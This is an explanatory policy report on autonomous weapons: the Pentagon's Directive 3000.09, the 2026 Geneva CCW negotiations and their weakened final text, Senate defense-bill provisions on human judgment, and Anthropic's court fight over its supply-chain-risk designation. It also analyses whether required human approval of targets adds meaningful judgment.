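The case for a faster process is that weapons and countermeasures now change quickly. Two days after signing the counter-drone memo, Hegseth said that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it", according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. The directive sets no deadline for the senior reviewers. If an enemy changed its camouflage every six weeks and each review took three months, a weapon that needed a new review every time its target-recognition software was retrained would always be about two changes behind.

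The sponsors could avoid this by asking for an approval broad enough to cover routine retraining. The reviewers would then have to decide how much the software may change before it needs new tests. If they allow too much change, the approval covers a recogniser that nobody has properly tested. Setting a deadline for reviews and specifying which tests to repeat after an update would save time without removing the review.

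There is little public evidence that the directive has delayed or blocked a useful weapon. The Pentagon said in 2019 that no weapon had needed the review, and Replicator fell short of its goal even though at least one of its first weapons, the Switchblade, left target selection to an operator. The prospect of a demanding review may have discouraged developers from proposing autonomous weapons at all, an effect that would be hard to see. But critics who blame the directive for delays should be able to name at least one weapon and say how long its review took.

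The directive's text supports critics who call it a weak limit. The deputy secretary can waive the review, deputy secretaries approved both versions of the directive, and Memorandum 11 shows that a president can order a rewrite in 90 days. The memorandum also creates no rights that an outsider could enforce in court. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision at the Pentagon, told NOTUS that he was not very worried about another update because he trusts the military to insist on reliable weapons. He still thought it would be useful for Congress to pass a law on the human role in decisions to use force.

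The directive does restrain everyone below the deputy secretary. A drone unit cannot lawfully authorize itself to use a new autonomous mode, and a service that wants to buy a weapon needs the agreement of officials outside that service. These checks matter because units under fire and offices with money to spend have the strongest reasons to skip safeguards. The checks offer much less protection if the Pentagon's leaders want to move quickly, and those leaders have been under presidential orders to do so since June.

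The Pentagon could make both complaints easier to judge by publishing how many weapons it reviewed, approved, rejected and exempted by waiver each year, and how long the reviews took. It could publish these figures without identifying any weapon.

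## The dispute over requiring human control

Directive 3000.09 lets senior officials decide how much human judgment a weapon needs, and the Pentagon can waive or rewrite the directive. Many governments and campaigners want a firmer rule that sets the minimum people must do. In 2026, diplomats in Geneva, senators in Washington and an AI company negotiating a contract pressed for such limits.

### What makes control meaningful

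The British campaign group Article 36 brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013. It argued that a person who presses a fire button without understanding what the computer has found is not in control. No definition has gained general acceptance since, but most proposals include some requirement for information, time, the ability to intervene and accountability.

In the launcher example, the officer needs to know that the truck could be a crane and that a bus has just pulled up. The officer also needs enough time to weigh this, a way to refuse or call off the attack, and a duty to answer for it afterwards. Having three of the four may not be enough, because an officer with ten minutes, an abort button and full responsibility still won't know about the bus if the image is an hour old.

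The draft that governments were discussing in Geneva at the end of 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), covered these components unevenly. (The initials stand for the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems.)

| Component | What the draft asked states to provide |
|---|---|
| Information | Realistic testing, training and displays that operators can understand |
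| Time | No minimum, only measures to reduce automation bias |
| Ability to intervene | Timely deactivation, or a mechanism such as self-destruction |
| Accountability | A responsible chain of command, and internal investigations of possible violations |

Most of these were things states "should" do. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, wanted them to be legal duties. In *Box IV* (2026), a statement to the March session, it asked negotiators to delete a phrase that presented the testing and training measures as additions to states' legal obligations. In *Box V* (2026), it welcomed the draft's principle that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine.

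The United States prefers the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, US officials argued that no fixed level would suit every weapon and situation. They also distinguished control over a machine from judgment about the use of force. For example, an operator could control every function of a weapon and still approve its targets without thinking. A commander who lets a missile steer itself gives up some control over it, but may get a result closer to what they intended.

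The distinction is sound, and Article 36 made much the same point about the fire button. But "appropriate" sets no minimum, so no one can use the phrase to show that officials have asked for too little.

### The Geneva talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 member states that restricts arms such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. The members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal, as The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) explains.

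From 2024 to 2026 the expert group met for 30 days, chaired by Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch. Its draft defined a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. On the last day, according to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair said for the record that the definition depends on a system's capabilities, and that the group had considered but not adopted proposals based on its designers' intent. The Pentagon's definitions are looser on this point. A drone whose owners promise never to use its autonomous mode would seem to meet the group's definition, but the Pentagon might treat it as semi-autonomous.

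The chair also explained that a "specific group of targets" is one that the people planning the attack have identified themselves, such as a particular formation. If they give the weapon only a class of targets and it determines which objects to attack, it is autonomous. The Pentagon makes a similar distinction between a formation of tanks and a model of tank.

#### What the draft allowed before September

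The December 2025 draft would have permitted all three arrangements. Its definition largely excluded weapons with a human in the loop but covered both supervised and unsupervised weapons. States could have used either kind within limits on target types, area, duration and number of engagements. They could not have used a weapon whose effects they were unable to anticipate and limit as the law of war requires.

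The draft also called for weapons that people can deactivate in time "and/or" that can destroy or disable themselves, so a munition with a timer and no radio link could arguably qualify. The chair had asked governments whether people could exercise control indirectly, before the weapon selects a target, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. The draft's phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" did not rule out such indirect control.

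#### What changed in September

The group adopted its final report overnight on 4 September 2026. The US and Russian delegations, each with around ten lawyers, worked behind closed doors for about 15 hours, according to Fakti, which relayed a Washington Post report based on three people familiar with the talks. One source called the result "death by a thousand small cuts".

Much of this is visible from the earlier drafts and from Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), which lists the deletions and names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on them. The main changes were:

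| Subject | Drafts before September | Final report |
|---|---|---|
| Wording on control | "Human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" |
| Predictable and reliable operation | Missing in December 2025, required in July 2026 | Removed |
| Traceable and explainable operation | Required in July 2026 | Removed |
| Ethics | "Due regard for ethical considerations" | Removed |
| Design and development | States had to take the rules into account in both | References removed |
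| Scope | International law, in particular the law of war | The law of war only |
| Human check of targets | Reportedly required for certain targets that AI had identified | Reportedly removed |

The change in word order mattered because it put "human" after "control". According to United Nations transcripts, Greece preferred the earlier wording but accepted the new one because the text made clear that humans exercise the control.

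The words "predictable" and "reliable", which were deleted from the draft in September, were recent additions. The December version contained neither word, and participants at an online consultation in January pointed this out, according to Acheson (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. By July the draft required both, as the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) shows.

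A requirement for reliable target selection would still matter, because a commander can sometimes anticipate the effects of even an unreliable weapon, as in the cleared sea area from the earlier example. The requirement would apply there too and would give testers something to measure.

The reported clause on checking targets is harder to assess because the December draft had no such clause. It called for "assessment of legal obligations by a human", particularly about the effects of the weapon's identification, selection and engagement functions, which a lawyer could do once, before launch. Either negotiators added a stricter check in 2026 or the Post's sources described this provision loosely. If the clause did require a person to look at particular targets before a strike, removing it was the biggest change, because it would have put a human in the loop for those attacks.

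Some of the weakening happened before September. Earlier versions had restricted the targets of autonomous weapons to military objects, which the ICRC took to mean things that are military by nature. The July draft dropped this restriction and had no ban on weapons that target people. The ICRC asked negotiators to restore the restriction and to prohibit any weapon triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person. The ICRC still considered the July draft strong enough to begin treaty negotiations.

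#### Why states disagreed

The United States wants something closer to guidelines than a treaty, arguing that the law of war already provides a framework. A senior diplomat told Reuters journalist Olivia Le Poidevin that the US position had hardened over the previous six months. The United States also sought flexibility on how people exercise judgment, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *States Reach Agreement at Autonomous Weapons Talks in Geneva*.

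Russia took a similar position at a meeting the following week, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Its delegate agreed that human control was important but wanted each state to choose its form, and saw no convincing case for new restrictions. Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. Türkiye, where STM makes the Kargu-2, had already stated for the record that the text should not be read as requiring constant, direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use.

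A state that attacks civilians breaks the law whatever weapon it uses, so the objection that existing law is enough is partly right. But the law of war does not specify how much a commander must know about each target before releasing a weapon that searches for it. The legal dispute over distinction is largely about this question, and a national guideline would let each state decide it for itself.

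#### The November conference

The CCW's review conference ended on 21 November with a compromise. The expert group has two years to develop an instrument and will recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Governments did not agree to negotiate a treaty.

Support for a treaty had been growing. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, including 70 CCW members, a majority of the membership. In October, 163 states backed a UN General Assembly committee's call to negotiate an instrument, and in November, by The News International's count, nearly 100 pushed for binding rules. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed a binding commitment, which was enough to block one under the consensus rule. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the path to a binding instrument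 was "still open", while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity.

Checking compliance would be difficult even with a treaty. The December draft relied on states to review their own weapons and investigate their own incidents, and made the exchange of legal-review practices voluntary. It provided for no inspectors, who would have a harder task than counting missiles because they could not tell from a drone's camera and computer whether its software waits for human approval. Records of how a weapon selected each target would be better evidence, and the deleted requirement for traceability could have encouraged states to keep them.

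### The Senate committee's text

On 10 June, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the fiscal 2027 defense authorization act. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), most of the draft's language on autonomy came from a bill by two Democratic senators, Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The committee's Republican majority accepted that language into the main text.

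The Pentagon would have to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment". It would also have to design and use its systems so that commanders and operators can "exercise ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". The first of these phrases repeats the directive's standard, but the committee adds some content to it. Systems would have to:

- allow human operators to supervise them
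- include ways to intervene or end an operation
- have fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control
- give their controllers adequate monitoring data
- keep records of target selection data and logic
- comply with international law, the rules of engagement and Pentagon policy

The senators' version is fairly close to meaningful human control, although it uses the American phrase. It covers information, intervention and accountability, but not time, which was also missing in Geneva.

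The text clearly permits a human in the loop or on the loop, but it may not permit full automation. A strict reading would rule out a munition that searches for targets without a communications link, because its crew could not intervene. A looser reading might allow it if the crew could supervise it whenever the link worked and a fail-safe took over when the link was lost. Senators could settle the point by adding a sentence about lost links. The committee doesn't seem hostile to autonomy in general, since it also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies.

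The only absolute prohibition would bar the Pentagon from using AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The Pentagon could still use AI to help choose nuclear targets, which a separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would forbid.

Compliance would be easier to check than under the Geneva text. Investigators could read the targeting records after a bad strike, and a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses would help them spot patterns. Congress could also see much of the evidence unavailable to the public. The Pentagon's operational test office would have to confirm that systems work "as anticipated in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries", but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, leaving fewer people to do more testing.

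A law would also be harder to undo than the 2023 directive. The committee would write the existing senior review into law, so the Pentagon could no longer abolish it on its own. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) argued in March that the Pentagon's January memo on AI had apparently removed the directive's requirement for human judgment. The directive was still the latest public text in December, so the memo's practical effect is uncertain.

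In July 2026 the provisions were still committee text. They will bind the Pentagon only if both chambers agree on them in the final act and the president signs it.

### Anthropic's contract

Anthropic signed a $200 million agreement with the Pentagon in July 2025. In later contract talks, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), it asked for assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for all lawful purposes.

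Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in February 2026 that current frontier models were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, but he did not rule out such weapons permanently. The Pentagon considers a supplier that can refuse a lawful use a military risk, because a commander may find in the middle of an operation that a tool does not work. On this view, elected officials and the law, not a company, should decide what the armed forces may do.

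The talks failed. That month President Trump and Defense Secretary Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security, and the government labelled the company a supply-chain risk. The government applied the label under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each use in a different court.

In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled against the government on the first. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reports that Lin found the designation was "unlawful retaliation". In her view, officials wanted to make an example of a company that had criticised them, and had no real basis for thinking it would sabotage its own model.

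On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing tasks the department considered authorised and necessary, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions but thought the law concerned "what Anthropic does, not why". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, saying the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

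Both rulings can stand because they interpret different statutes. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) advises contractors that the second designation remains in force despite the California injunction, so they must still keep Claude out of the Pentagon work it covers. Other federal agencies can still use Claude. After the appeals ruling, Anthropic said it was considering further review.

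Neither court decided whether fully autonomous weapons are lawful or wise. The case was about whether a supplier's limits can justify excluding it.

#### What the limit would have covered

Anthropic's condition would have allowed a human in the loop or on the loop, but not full automation. Under it, the Pentagon could still have used Claude with Maven to suggest targets for people to approve, so the condition would not have affected a strike like the one at Minab. The Pentagon's demand would have allowed all three arrangements, subject to the law and the directive.

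Anthropic would have found it hard to check whether the Pentagon was meeting the condition. A picture of a truck sent to a model for labeling does not show whether an officer will look at the label or a drone will act on it. The company would have needed access to the Pentagon's records, or an auditor with clearance, to find out how the military had connected the model to weapons. It could also have built refusals into the model, which would have made the promise easier to enforce, but the appeals court treated its ability to build in such restrictions as evidence of the risk. After this ruling, another supplier that wants to restrict military uses will probably have to rely on what the Pentagon writes into the contract.

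A contract also covers only one company, so the Pentagon can buy another model. Munitions that search for vehicles mostly need a small recognition model rather than a chatbot. Anthropic's refusal could make some kinds of automation slower or more expensive, but it could not set a rule for US forces.

### Would rivals ignore the rule?

Some states would probably not follow a rule requiring human control. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* quotes a Russian diplomat who told a UN debate in 2023 that while many delegations put human control first, Russia's priorities were "somewhat different". Russia has probably already used the V2U drone without an operator. Treaties can also lose members when a threat grows. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all left the treaty banning anti-personnel mines in 2025 and 2026 because they feared Russia, which had never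 joined.

How much this matters depends on what a force would lose by obeying the rule. In the earlier example of 100 drones under jamming, a force that required a person's approval would give up 30 attacks. That is a real loss against an enemy with strong jammers, especially deep in enemy territory. The loss would be much smaller where communication links work, or where a commander would not trust the drones to choose targets anyway.

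A country also does not always need to answer a rival's weapon with the same kind. If Russia sends drones that pick their own targets, the most urgent need is air defence that reacts in time. The Geneva draft and the Senate text would both allow supervised defences. An American drone that hunts unsupervised in a town would do little to stop the Russian drones. The objection is strongest for attacks on radars, launchers and warships beyond radio range, and weakest for weapons that target people. A treaty could treat the two differently, as the ICRC proposes.

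US armed forces already obey rules that some of their enemies break, partly because mistakes can cause friendly fire and lose them access to allied bases. The United States is in a poor position to argue that Russia would ignore a rule if, as reported, US diplomats worked with Russia's to loosen the text. Other countries could also argue that the United States would ignore a rule. CIGI notes that the United States, China, Israel and Russia refused to sign a recent joint declaration on military AI.

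### Does a required approval add judgment?

A rule that requires only that a person approve each target could change very little. The reports of 20-second checks in Israel's Lavender system, and the experiments on automation bias, suggest that approval can easily become a formality. Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, records the same worry at the March session in Geneva, where participants wanted to protect the substance of human decisions as well as their form.

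Human approval may even do harm if it is only a formality. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system they barely controlled, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs a crash. An officer who approves hundreds of targets from a screen, with no access to the underlying intelligence, could be in that position. The force would then hold the officer formally accountable, which would be unfair because the officer lacked the information and time to judge the targets.

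But if officers catch no mistakes when they approve targets, that is at least as much a reason to improve the approval step as to remove it. Suppose 50 of 1,000 proposed targets are wrong. If the officers catch none of them, a fully automated system would attack the same 50, only sooner. If better information let the officers catch 20, removing them would lead to 20 more wrong attacks.

A rule could require the conditions for judgment, such as enough time, as well as approval. If it set a minimum of ten minutes' review per target, a force that wanted to approve 1,000 targets in a day would need 167 hours of review, or seven officers on duty around the clock. With only four on duty, it could approve 576. The force would have to add staff or slow down, which a rule requiring only a signature would not make it do.

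Ten minutes is an arbitrary figure, far too long for an incoming missile and far too short for a building that nobody has checked in seven years. An officer can also spend ten minutes looking at the wrong entry in a database. A better rule might set different minimums for different targets and require the officer to see how old the intelligence is. Auditors could compare the times in the approval log with the minimum, and could plant known errors among the proposed targets to see how many the officers reject. Officers who approved nearly all the planted errors would be exercising very little judgment, however long they took.
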